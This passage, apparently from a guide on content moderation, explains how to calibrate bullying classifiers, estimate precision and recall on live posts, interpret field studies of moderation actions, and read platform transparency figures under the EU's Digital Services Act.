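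The correction is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of bullying divided by the probability of no bullying. By Bayes' theorem, the odds for a post are the odds before reading it times a factor for how much more often its text occurs in bullying than in harmless posts. Changing the prevalence changes only the starting odds. So:

real odds = odds from the score × (odds of bullying on the platform / odds of bullying in the training data)

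A score of 0.90 means odds of 9. The odds of bullying are 1 in balanced training data and 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.001, at a prevalence of 0.1%. Multiplying 9 by 0.001 gives corrected odds of about 0.009, a probability of 0.9%. If the score of 0.62 for "Nobody wants you here" came from balanced data, the corrected probability is 0.16%.

The thresholds in the table apply to corrected probabilities, which correspond to very high raw scores. A 2% chance of bullying, enough to send a post to review, corresponds to a raw score of 0.953. The 95% chance required for deletion without review corresponds to a raw score of 0.99995. An operator who sets the deletion threshold at a raw score of 0.95 because it seems strict will delete some posts that have only about a 2% chance of being bullying.

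Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that prevalence and costs affect the best threshold only through a single ratio, the prevalence times the cost of a miss, divided by the share of harmless posts times the cost of a wrong flag. It is easy to count one of them twice, for example by giving bullying posts extra weight in training because misses are costly and then lowering the threshold for the same reason. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan proved how to build the costs into the training data by changing the share of harmless examples, but he also argues that this has little effect on some standard types of classifier. Leaving the training data alone and correcting the score afterwards is easier to check.

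Like the precision formula, the correction assumes that only the prevalence changes. If the platform's harmless posts are easier to classify than those in the training data, the true figure for a raw score of 0.90 may well be higher than 0.9%. Once the operator has labelled enough live posts, the observed shares should replace the formula. Neither method changes the order of posts in the review queue.

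An LLM that answers only yes or no gives no score to correct, but the operator can label a sample of the posts it marks yes and use the share that are bullying as the probability for all of them. If that share is 30%, those posts belong in the review queue, however confident the model's explanations sound.

### Measuring precision and recall on live posts

The safest start is a silent run, in which the classifier scores live posts for a week or two without acting on them. This shows how many posts each threshold would flag per day, before anyone has had a post removed or changed their wording to avoid removal. The flagged posts also stay up, so reviewers can read them along with the replies.

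To estimate precision, reviewers label a random sample of the flagged posts. If 90% of 400 sampled flags are right, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The operator needs a separate sample for each action and each main language. Mixing in unflagged posts also helps, because reviewers who know the software flagged a post may be quicker to agree.

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a check like this that Twitter ran before an experiment with prompts. The classifier was a BERT model fine-tuned to detect threats, sexual harassment and attacks on individuals in English replies. Two months before launch, the team drew 2,500 random replies that would have triggered a prompt and showed each one, with the tweet it answered, to five annotators. By majority vote, the annotators judged 95% of the replies toxic.

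The sampling error on that 95% is about one percentage point, but the annotators could label only 1,929 of the replies because users had deleted the others or made them private. Precision could therefore be anywhere from 73%, if every missing reply was harmless, to 96%, if every one was toxic. Missing posts probably include more abuse than average, so the true figure is likely near the top of that range. The annotators judged whether a reply was rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion, which is a much broader and more common category than bullying. The check gave no estimate of recall because nobody looked at the replies the classifier did not flag.

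#### Finding the bullying that the classifier missed

Labelling a random sample of posts gives a direct estimate of recall, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 100 bullying posts means labelling about 100,000. If the classifier flagged 80 of those 100, its estimated recall is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.88.

Sampling by score takes fewer labels. The operator divides the posts into score bands, has reviewers label a larger share of the high bands, and scales up the count from each band to estimate the band's total. The table shows an invented example with a million posts.

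| Score band | Posts | Labelled | Bullying found | Estimated bullying in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 200 | 800 |
| Just below the threshold | 18,000 | 3,000 | 20 | 120 |
| Middle | 180,000 | 12,000 | 4 | 60 |
| Lowest | 800,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Precision is 200 / 500, or 40%. The classifier flagged 800 of an estimated 980 bullying posts, so recall is about 0.82, with a margin of roughly 0.07. That margin is slightly smaller than the one from 100,000 random posts, and it requires a fifth of the labels.

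That margin is overstated, because finding no bullying in 5,000 posts from the lowest band doesn't prove that the band has none. The true rate could be as high as about 0.06%, which across 800,000 posts would be 480 cases and would lower recall to 0.55. To limit the possible number of hidden cases to 50, reviewers would have to read about 48,000 posts from that band and find no bullying. This would bring the total to 63,500 labels, which is still fewer than 100,000 but no longer only a fifth as many.

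For bullying, the lowest score band needs particular care, because a post like "lovely hair again" would end up there. User reports are an extra source of evidence that takes little effort to collect. If victims report posts that the classifier scored near zero, and reviewers who read the history agree with them, the band contains some bullying. Reports can prove that the classifier misses such cases, but they can't show how many, since most victims may never report anything.

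#### When the reviewers are wrong

At low prevalence, small labelling errors greatly distort measured recall. Suppose reviewers recognise all 100 bullying posts in a random sample of 100,000 but also mark 0.5% of the harmless posts as bullying, which adds about 500 false cases. If the classifier flags 80 of the real cases and correctly passes the 500 harmless posts, its measured recall is 80 / 600, or 13%, instead of 80%. In the table above, a single mistaken label in the lowest band would add 160 false cases to the estimate.

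The remedy is to have a second person reread every post marked as bullying, with the thread and the accounts' earlier contact in view. If two readers each wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless posts as bullying, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly mark only two or three of the same posts in 100,000. Real reviewers will share more mistakes than that, because the same ambiguous joke tends to mislead both of them. Rereading the marked posts also cannot catch bullying that the first reader missed. Mixing in posts whose correct labels specialists have already agreed on gives an estimate of how often that happens.

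### Keeping the measurement up to date

The results of a silent run go out of date as users' language changes, and Kath and colleagues warn that this can happen unnoticed. Some of the change is a reaction to the system itself. Katsaros and colleagues examined 100 tweets that users had edited after a prompt, and in 18 of them the main change was to disguise a swear word with asterisks or other characters.

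The number of flags per day won't reliably reveal a fall in recall. In the example, the classifier flags 2,000 posts, of which 800 are bullying. If new slang cut its recall from about 0.8 to 0.6, it would flag about 1,800, a 10% drop that a school holiday could just as easily cause. A fresh labelled sample would show a fall in recall that large, but with 100 bullying posts in each sample, a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would be too small to distinguish from sampling variation.

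Rerunning the classifier on a fixed set of old posts shows whether the software itself has changed. This matters when an outside company supplies the model, because the company may update it without notice, as happened with Perspective. If scores on the old posts are stable but recall on new posts has fallen, the language or the users have changed.

The labels from random samples should also go into the training data. A classifier trained only on reviewers' decisions about flagged posts gets corrections for its false alarms but no examples of the kinds of bullying it misses.

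#### Appeals and suspensions as evidence

Appeals are an unreliable measure of error because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those the system acted against. Suppose a platform deletes 1,000 posts and 200 of the deletions are wrong. If one in ten users appeals a wrong deletion and one in twenty appeals a correct one, there are 60 appeals. If reviewers decide all of them correctly, they restore 20 posts. The platform could report that it overturned 33% of appeals or 2% of deletions, and neither number is close to the true error rate of 20%. Appeals also give no information about bullying the system missed, because it made no decision for the victim to appeal. They are most useful as a source of examples, particularly if many successful appeals involve the same phrase or dialect.

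Account suspensions are a poor substitute for labels too. To check whether Twitter users had been suspended for the tweets in their hate speech study, Tonneau and colleagues looked at everything else those users posted on the same day. Among users whose sampled tweet was neutral, scam content made up 23.2% of the other tweets from suspended users, compared with 0.2% for users who weren't suspended. Scoring a classifier against suspensions would partly measure how well it finds spammers.

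### Does acting on flags reduce harm?

The measures so far all describe whether a decision was right. The cost table also relies on an assumption about how much harm each action prevents, and estimating that requires studying what people do afterwards. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) concludes from earlier field studies that no single action works equally well for all users and outcomes.

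#### Prompts before posting

Twitter's experiment ran for six weeks in early 2021 and included 219,052 users. The first time a user wrote a reply that scored above the threshold, the system randomly assigned them to see a prompt or not. The prompt showed the draft, which the user could edit, delete or post unchanged.

Users posted 69% of the prompted tweets unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Only about a third of the revisions made the tweet less offensive. Over the whole period, users who could receive prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group (5.80 per user compared with 6.20). Their total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompts don't seem to have discouraged people from replying.

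Some of the effect lasted beyond the moment of posting. Compared with the control group, 12.9% fewer users in the prompted group wrote five or more replies that qualified for a prompt. Other people's replies to the tweets were also slightly less likely to be offensive, at 2.9% compared with 3.1%. But users cancelled less often with each further prompt, so the effect might shrink once prompts become routine.

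The classifier that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies, so disguising a swear word could contribute to the 6.4% reduction without making the reply any kinder. About 4% of prompted tweets were edited this way. The reduction is not only an artefact, since annotators judged a third of the edited tweets harmless and 9% of prompted tweets were never posted, but its exact size is uncertain. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

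#### Deleting and hiding

Facebook's thresholds made it possible to study deletion without an experiment. A comment that scores just above a threshold is much like one that scores just below it, but the system acts only on the first. Comparing what happens after each, a method called regression discontinuity, comes close to a random trial. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied it to 412 million public comments by American adults in the summer of 2022. The classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if it scored above one threshold, and deleted it and warned its author if it scored above a higher one.

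The table gives the effect of deletion on authors with no recent violations. Rule-breaking is the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Days after the comment | Change in rule-breaking comments | Change in all posts and comments |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.12 | −4.6 |
| 14 | −0.14 | −5.7 |
| 21 | −0.20 | −4.0 (not significant) |
| 28 | −0.19 | −2.0 (not significant) |

Deletion roughly halved rule-breaking in the first week, when people whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 rule-breaking comments and 13 comments in total. After four weeks, people whose comments had been deleted were commenting about as much as before, but they still broke the rules less. In threads with at most 20 comments, deletion also reduced later rule-breaking by other people, which suggests that it kept some quarrels from spreading. There was no clear effect in longer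 threads.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's later behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports the same result from two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the first, the system hid an offensive comment only after a user reported it, and views of such comments fell by 12%. In the second, it hid posts and comments from the newsfeed as soon as Perspective gave them a toxicity score of 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but users visited, read and wrote as much as before, and the amount of offensive content they wrote did not fall significantly.

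That last finding is weaker than the size of the trials suggests, because very few Nextdoor users write anything offensive. The researchers estimated that the trials could reliably detect only a fall of roughly half or more in offensive comments. A reduction as small as Twitter's 6.4% would have gone unnoticed.

Grüning and Katsaros think deletion works better than hiding because the author of a deleted comment receives a notice, while the author of a hidden one does not. This explanation is plausible but untested, since Facebook also deleted and hid comments with different scores. Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Short of Suspension*, offer some support. They found that warning Twitter users about possible suspension reduced their hateful language for a time. A conversation may add little to a warning. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, invited Reddit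 users whose toxic comments moderators had removed to talk with an LLM chatbot about their behaviour. About a fifth of the conversations included some self-reflection, but among the 893 participants, those who had talked with a chatbot were not significantly less toxic over the next month than the control group.

#### Suspensions on a platform with many teenagers

The largest experiments that include teenagers come from the game platform Roblox. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) randomly varied the length of suspensions for users aged 13 and over, about 30% of whom were 13 to 16. Every case began with a report from another user.

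| | First violation in a month | Second violation in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 511,304 | 262,745 |
| Suspensions compared | 1 day and 1 hour | 3 days and 1 day |
| Reoffended after the shorter suspension | 27% | 47% |
| Relative change with the longer one | −6.7% | −8.1% |
| Relative change three weeks after the start | −3.1% | −4.6% |

In absolute terms, suspending users for a day instead of an hour stopped about two in a hundred from reoffending during the study. Part of this is because the count began when the suspension did, and a suspended account can't break rules. But the difference at three weeks shows that some of the effect outlasted the suspension. The effect was largest for users with no earlier violations on record (−12.6%) and smallest for those with five or more (−4.4%), whom a victim of persistent bullying would most want stopped. Many users also seem to have got around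 the suspension with a second account.

The trials covered nearly every kind of violation, and the paper doesn't report results for bullying separately. Every group also received a suspension, so the results compare two punishments and can't show how much either achieves beyond taking no action.

Violations can also fall because people leave. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* found that after Reddit closed about 2,000 communities in 2020, 15.6% of the affected users abandoned the site and the others became 4.1% less toxic (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024). *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* found that moderation in a Call of Duty game both reduced disruptive behaviour and discouraged disruptive players from playing (Kocielnik, Li and colleagues, 2025). The remaining users may welcome either outcome,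 but if a bully continues on another app, the platform's figures improve even though the victim is still being bullied.

#### Effects on the people who read the posts

Two experiments used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from volunteers for six weeks, without the platforms' involvement. *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports the earlier one, which had 742 participants who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. It found that hiding toxic posts led people to spend less time on the sites and made their own posts less toxic. This conflicts with the results from Nextdoor, but the two studies used different thresholds. The extension hid everything with a toxicity score of at least 0.2, which ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains as content that at least two people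 in ten would call toxic. Nextdoor's threshold of 0.70 left much more hostility in view.

In the later experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid posts scoring above 0.33 on Facebook, X and Reddit for some of their 664 participants. This raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding random harmless posts had no such effect. The filter also made participants feel lonelier, and the effect was stronger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, so the researchers suspect that it cut them off from what their friends were arguing about.

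Given this result, an operator can't assume that hiding more toxic posts makes readers happier, especially at a threshold low enough to hide ordinary arguments between friends. But the result does not show that victims are better off seeing the abuse, because the participants were desktop users reading a general feed, and most of what the extension hid was probably not about them. The researchers also warn against reading the result as a case against moderation.

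#### What a trial on bullying would have to measure

None of these studies followed the targets of bullying. Those that measured behaviour counted offensive or rule-breaking posts, so classmates who switched from insults to sarcastic compliments such as "lovely hair again" would register as a success. Huang and colleagues note that harm can continue after moderation, because the victim still suffers psychologically or because the material keeps circulating elsewhere.

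A trial could measure bullying more directly by following pairs of people. The main outcome would be whether the target receives more hostile messages from the same group, from any account, within, say, four weeks. Reviewers who can see the history would judge this, and a short survey could ask targets whether the bullying had stopped, including on other apps. Leaving bullying untouched to create a control group would be hard to justify, but a platform can compare two actions, as Roblox did, or cases on either side of an existing threshold, as in the Facebook study.

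If 40% of targets hear from the same people again under the current action and a better one would reduce that to 35%, such a trial would need only about 1,500 targets in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Everyone who attacks the same person would have to receive the same treatment, because a classmate who keeps posting can draw the others back in.

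## What platforms report about their own moderation

Only the platform can draw random samples of its live posts and moderation decisions, so everyone else has to rely on the figures it publishes. Meta reports five figures for bullying and harassment. In December 2025 it added enforcement precision, which covers all its rules together.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
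| Content actioned | Posts and comments that Meta acted on as bullying | Whether they were bullying, and how much Meta missed |
| Proactive rate | Share of those that Meta found before a user reported them | Bullying that neither the software nor users caught |
| Prevalence | Estimated share of all views that were views of bullying | Bullying that nobody can recognise without context |
| Appealed content | Decisions that users appealed | Wrong decisions that nobody appealed |
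| Restored content | Posts that Meta removed and later put back | Wrong removals that nobody corrected |
| Enforcement precision | Share of all removals that were correct | Any separate result for bullying, and everything Meta missed |

None of the six is recall, the share of all bullying that the platform catches.

### Content actioned and the proactive rate

The proactive rate is the share of removed posts that a platform's software found before users reported them. It is easily confused with recall, the share of all bullying posts that the software found. Suppose a platform has 1,000 bullying posts. Its software finds 90, users report another 10, and the platform removes all 100. The proactive rate is 90%, but the platform has missed 900 posts. If it stopped acting on users' reports, the rate would rise to 100%.

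Mistaken removals can raise both figures. If the software also removed 400 harmless posts, content actioned would rise from 100 to 500 and the proactive rate from 90% to 98%.

A fall in these figures is just as hard to interpret. Meta acted on far less bullying in the second quarter of 2025, and found less of it before users reported it, according to Social Media Today. Meta had decided in January to wait for a user report before acting on most bullying, so both figures would have fallen even if the amount of bullying had not changed.

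Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. But a platform can reduce its mistakes just by removing fewer posts. Suppose it used to remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and now removes 250, 25 of them wrongly. Its mistakes have fallen by 75%, but its precision is still 90%, and it now removes 225 violating posts instead of 900. Some of Meta's reduction may well have come from better decisions, but a count of mistakes can't show how much.

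### Prevalence by views

Prevalence is the most informative of the five bullying figures because estimating it requires someone to check posts that the system left up. Meta labels samples of content for violations (Meta, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024*, 2024) and reports the result as a share of views.

Davis and Bhattacharyya's 2021 post on Meta's approach to bullying gave the first figures, 0.14–0.15% for Facebook and 0.05–0.06% for Instagram. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gave the figures for the end of 2024 and early 2025.

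| Period | Bullying as a share of views on Facebook |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | 0.14–0.15% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | An increase, largely from changes in labelling |
| First half of 2026 | Not among the changes that Meta lists |

A prevalence of 0.07–0.08% means that seven or eight of every 10,000 views are of bullying content. Someone who looks at 200 posts and comments a day would see about one case a week on average. The early 2025 increase may have been tiny, since the top of the earlier range and the bottom of the later one are both 0.07%.

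#### What the measure excludes

Meta counts only bullying "where a deeper understanding of context or meaning is not necessary" to decide that it breaks the rules. The four classmates' daily "lovely hair again" would therefore not count. An insult that breaks the rules only if its target complains would presumably not count either, since a labeller can't tell from the text whether the target has complained.

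The true prevalence of bullying must be higher than the published figure, by an unknown amount. The excluded cases are also the hardest for classifiers to detect, and the published figure would fall if bullies merely switched from open insults to sarcasm.

Counting by views also gives little weight to bullying within a small group. Suppose classmates write 100 cruel comments about a girl, each seen by 20 people, and a stranger's insulting post about someone else gets 200,000 views. Together, these 101 items account for 202,000 views of bullying. If the platform had stopped the stranger's post before anyone saw it, prevalence would have been 99% lower, even though the 100 comments about the girl would still be online.

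Prevalence and content actioned can't be combined to calculate recall, because prevalence counts views and content actioned counts posts. A post that Meta removes after a day also adds to both, since people have already seen it.

#### When the labelling changes

Several changes in Meta's prevalence figures came from changes in how it measures prevalence. In the second quarter of 2024, better training of labellers raised the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook. A year later, the figure for nudity on Instagram rose, although Meta says that views of such content did not increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase in bullying on Facebook largely to new reviewer training and workflows. If better labelling found more bullying, the earlier figures were probably too low.

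Meta is again changing how it measures prevalence. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers late 2025 despite its name, announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence starting with the next reports. Figures for 2026 may therefore not be comparable with earlier ones, including those in the table.

AI labelling could make prevalence estimates more consistent and allow larger samples. But the estimates could miss bullying if the same model also enforces the rules. Suppose an LLM recognises 80% of bullying and removes it before anyone sees it. The LLM fails to recognise the remaining 20%, so if it then labels the sample, it will find no bullying. A different model would make some of the same mistakes, so people still need to label part of the sample. Meta's announcement did not specify which models it would use or how much of their labelling people would check.

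### How often Meta's removals are correct

Meta first published its enforcement precision in December 2025. It reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of that year. By the end of June 2026, according to Meta, the averages were around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

Meta also stated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on the two platforms. This is close to a false positive rate, since nearly all content is harmless. The figure is low partly because Meta removed less than 1% of content for any reason, so the share wrongly removed would have been below 1% even if every removal had been a mistake. The number of wrong removals can still be large, because Meta's users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 300 billion would be 300 million.

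The overall precision is almost useless for estimating the precision of bullying removals. If bullying made up 2% of removals and half of those were wrong, overall precision would still be 91% as long as 92% of the other removals were correct. Bullying is probably harder than average to judge, so its precision is more likely to be below the overall figure than above it.

An average over several months can also hide a bad week. Late in 2025, a software bug at Meta more than doubled false positives for what the company called a very brief period. If Meta normally made 10 wrong removals for every 90 correct ones, and the bug doubled the wrong ones for one week out of thirteen, precision would fall from 90% to 82% that week, but the quarterly figure would fall only to 89.3%.

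Precision can rise because the classifier has improved or because the platform has raised its threshold and now removes only the clearest cases. Raising the threshold lowers recall. Without a recall figure for the same period, the increase in precision on Instagram could have either cause.

### Appeals and reversals

Before Meta published the precision of its moderation, outsiders often used appeals as a substitute. *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, by Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute, applies this approach to late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in one quarter to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled, so Meta had probably wrongly removed more posts than before. Davy could not work out how many more, because most people whose posts are wrongly removed may never appeal, and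 some groups appeal more readily than others.

Two platforms with the same precision can have very different reversal rates. Suppose each removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and decides every appeal correctly. The first has a simple appeal form, and appeals come from half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed and a tenth of those whose posts were rightly removed. That makes 50 justified appeals out of 140, a reversal rate of 36%. The second has an awkward form that only a tenth of each group completes, which makes 10 justified appeals out of 100. Its reversal rate of 10% looks better, although its removals are no more accurate and it restored only 10 posts, compared with 50 on the first platform.

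Some companies nevertheless used appeals to measure accuracy. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act Truly a Transparency Machine* found that TikTok defined its "accuracy rate" as the share of removed content that it did not reinstate after an appeal. By that definition, a platform with a precision of 80% could report an accuracy of 98% if it reinstated only 2% of the posts it removed.

The number of posts Meta restores is not an exact count of its moderation mistakes. Meta also restores posts when circumstances change or when it finds a problem without an appeal, and it does not allow appeals in cases of extreme safety concern.

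In the European Union, a user who loses an appeal to the platform can take the dispute to an independent settlement body. The body's reversal rate is an even poorer estimate of precision, because it reviews only cases that someone cared enough about to pursue twice. If the platform had already corrected its obvious mistakes, most of the remaining disputes would be borderline, and a high reversal rate would mainly show that the body judges borderline cases differently from the platform.

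Reversal rates can't measure recall either, even though EU rules let people complain when a platform refuses to act on their report. Suppose software removes 500 of 1,000 bullying posts. Victims report 50 of the rest, and the platform wrongly rejects 20 of those reports. Five of the rejected victims complain, and four win. The reversal rate is 80%, but the platform has caught only 534 of the 1,000 posts, and nobody filed a complaint about 465 of the 466 it missed. The right to complain also applies only to reports of illegal content, and much bullying is legal even though it breaks a platform's rules.

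### What the EU requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, requires platforms to report on their moderation. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must do so twice a year. Their reports must include "indicators of accuracy" for their automated systems, broken down by official EU language. The law itself doesn't define these indicators, and companies chose their own measures in early reports.

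*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the common template that now applies. The template covers accuracy, precision and recall, with separate rows for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. The instructions give no formulas, and companies have to describe their own methods and the data behind the results.

The missing definition matters most for recall, which the template requests "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this recall would always be 100%, because every violation among the removed posts is one the system caught. To calculate a meaningful recall, a company has to include posts the system left up, and the template does not specify which ones.

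Which violations a platform counts can greatly change the recall it reports. Suppose a platform has 1,000 violating posts. Software removes 500, reviewers and users find another 50, and nobody notices the remaining 450. The software's recall is 50% if the company estimates all violations from a random sample, but 500 / 550, or 91%, if it counts only the violations it knows about.

#### Does the law ask for the wrong figures?

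Davy distinguishes operational metrics, such as the number of removals and appeals, from evaluation metrics, such as precision, recall and prevalence, which require a person to judge whether decisions were right. He compares relying on operational metrics to relying on police records, which leave out unreported crimes. Statisticians fill that gap by surveying victims, whereas a platform can simply sample its own posts.

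Companies have long known how to produce these figures. Davy, a former data scientist who worked on moderation at the design company Canva, writes that companies use evaluation metrics internally. In 2019 an expert group commissioned by Facebook urged the company to publish precision and recall for human and automated decisions, and warned against using appeal reversals as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures.

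That objection is partly valid for bullying, since trained annotators often disagree about what counts as bullying. But the same disagreement affects estimates of prevalence, which Meta publishes. A company could have two people label each sampled post and report how often they agreed.

Davy traces the DSA's choice of metrics to a 2020 consultation in which the Commission asked companies what their voluntary reports contained. The final list closely resembles the options in that questionnaire, so the law mostly made compulsory what companies such as Facebook and Google had already chosen to publish. Because the list is part of the legislation, it is hard to revise when a metric turns out to be misleading.

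Two of Davy's points need correcting. Meta released an overall precision figure in December 2025, about a month before he posted that it did not publish its precision. He is right that the implementing regulation sets no formulas for metrics, but it did not leave their definitions alone entirely, since its template names precision and recall and calls for a measure of users' exposure, such as the share of views that go to violating content.

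His criticism still applies to human decisions. The template requires accuracy figures for automated systems but makes them optional for human reviewers. This is a serious gap for bullying, because moderation depends heavily on whether reviewers respond correctly to victims' reports.

### The first reports under the common template

The largest platforms published their first reports in the new format by the end of February 2026, covering July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the reports for eight platforms. The first three columns of figures below are the companies' own overall results for automated moderation, rounded. They cover all kinds of violation, not just bullying.

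| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Below 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Below 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | About 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
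| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |

#### How accuracy can be 1.00 when half the violations get through

If 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, a system with Facebook's precision (0.96) and recall (0.52) catches 520 violations, misses 480, and wrongly flags about 22 harmless posts. Those 502 mistakes in a million decisions give an accuracy of 0.9995, which rounds to 1.00. A program that flagged nothing would make 1,000 mistakes, and its accuracy of 0.999 would also round to 1.00.

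YouTube's figures for user content show an even starker contrast between accuracy and recall. The system's recall was 0.0015, meaning it caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. Its accuracy was 0.989, the same score a program that flagged nothing would get on data with 1.1% violations.

That recall is so low that YouTube probably measured something other than the share of violations its software catches. The company reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative in those six months. If even half of those were correct actions by software, a recall of 0.0015 would imply about 10 billion violations. YouTube also gave ranges instead of averages for its automated systems, so its results are less exact than they look.

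#### What the three figures reveal about the test data

The last column of the table is not in the companies' reports. It follows from the other three, if each company used the standard formulas on a single set of posts. Let p be the share of violations in that set, P the precision and R the recall. Missed violations make up p(1 − R) of all posts, and wrong flags make up pR(1 − P) / P. Together they are all the mistakes, so

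1 − accuracy = p × [(1 − R) + R(1 − P) / P].

For TikTok, the part in square brackets is 0.085 and the share of mistakes is 0.082, which makes p about 0.96. Almost every post in TikTok's test data seems to have been a violation. Flagging every post would have given an accuracy of about 0.96, higher than TikTok's 0.918.

TikTok, X and Pinterest most likely tested their systems on posts that software or users had already flagged, since no platform's ordinary posts are mostly violations. Such a test set leaves out violations that nobody noticed, which inflates recall. Except for Snapchat's, every system in the table with a recall above 0.9 was tested on data that was more than half violations. On data with less than 2% violations, the highest recall is 0.73.

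Facebook's recall of 0.52 is therefore no evidence that it misses more than TikTok, which reported 0.938. Facebook may have used a test closer to its real mix of posts. Rounding makes some of the implied shares uncertain (Pinterest's could be anywhere from 63% to 86%), but it can't explain the difference between 1% and 96%.

Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84. With that precision and recall, accuracy can't be lower than about 0.89 on any data, so the company must have used different posts for different metrics, or a different formula for at least one of them.

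Facebook's precision of 0.96 in the EU is also higher than the roughly 90% that Meta reports for all removals worldwide. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the EU figure covers automated moderation, whereas the global one includes decisions by human reviewers and posts from every country.

#### Languages, categories and counts

A breakdown by language would help outsiders see whether moderation is worse in languages with fewer speakers. Facebook and Instagram gave one for all 24 official EU languages, and X gave one for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn inconsistently, first saying it gave figures for 22 languages and later criticising it for reporting by country.

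The new format also sorts decisions into common categories. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), people can now easily compare how many decisions platforms make in areas such as cyber violence. The blogger Maynard objects that each platform's policy still determines what belongs in a category. A platform with a narrow definition of harassment will report fewer cases than one with a broad definition, even if their users behave the same way.

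The counts themselves are unreliable too. The DSA also requires platforms to submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million of these records with the companies' reports for the same six months. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, the two sources should match:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
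|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

An outsider also cannot use the database to count how many posts software deleted without a person reading them. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled none of their database records as fully automated. X labelled almost all of its records as manual but reported making practically every decision on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. They suspect that separate teams prepare the reports and the database records.

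### Meta's evidence for replacing reviewers with LLMs

Meta's move from human reviewers to LLMs during 2026 has made good accuracy figures more important. Meta defends the change by citing tests in which the LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both figures are relative to the human reviewers' results, which Meta hasn't published.

If human reviewers correctly remove 900 posts and wrongly remove 100, their precision is 90%. An LLM that made 10% more correct removals and 13% fewer wrong ones would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, for a precision of 92%. If the humans had made 500 correct removals and 500 wrong ones, the same improvement would raise precision from 50% to 56%. The effect on recall also depends on the starting point. Finding 10% more violations would raise recall from 0.80 to 0.88, or from 0.30 to 0.33.

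It is also unclear what Meta counts as a mistake. The calculation above assumes that the term means wrong removals, but it could include missed violations or the choice of the wrong rule. In its statement, Meta gave no sample size, languages or margin of error, and did not explain who decided which answers were correct.

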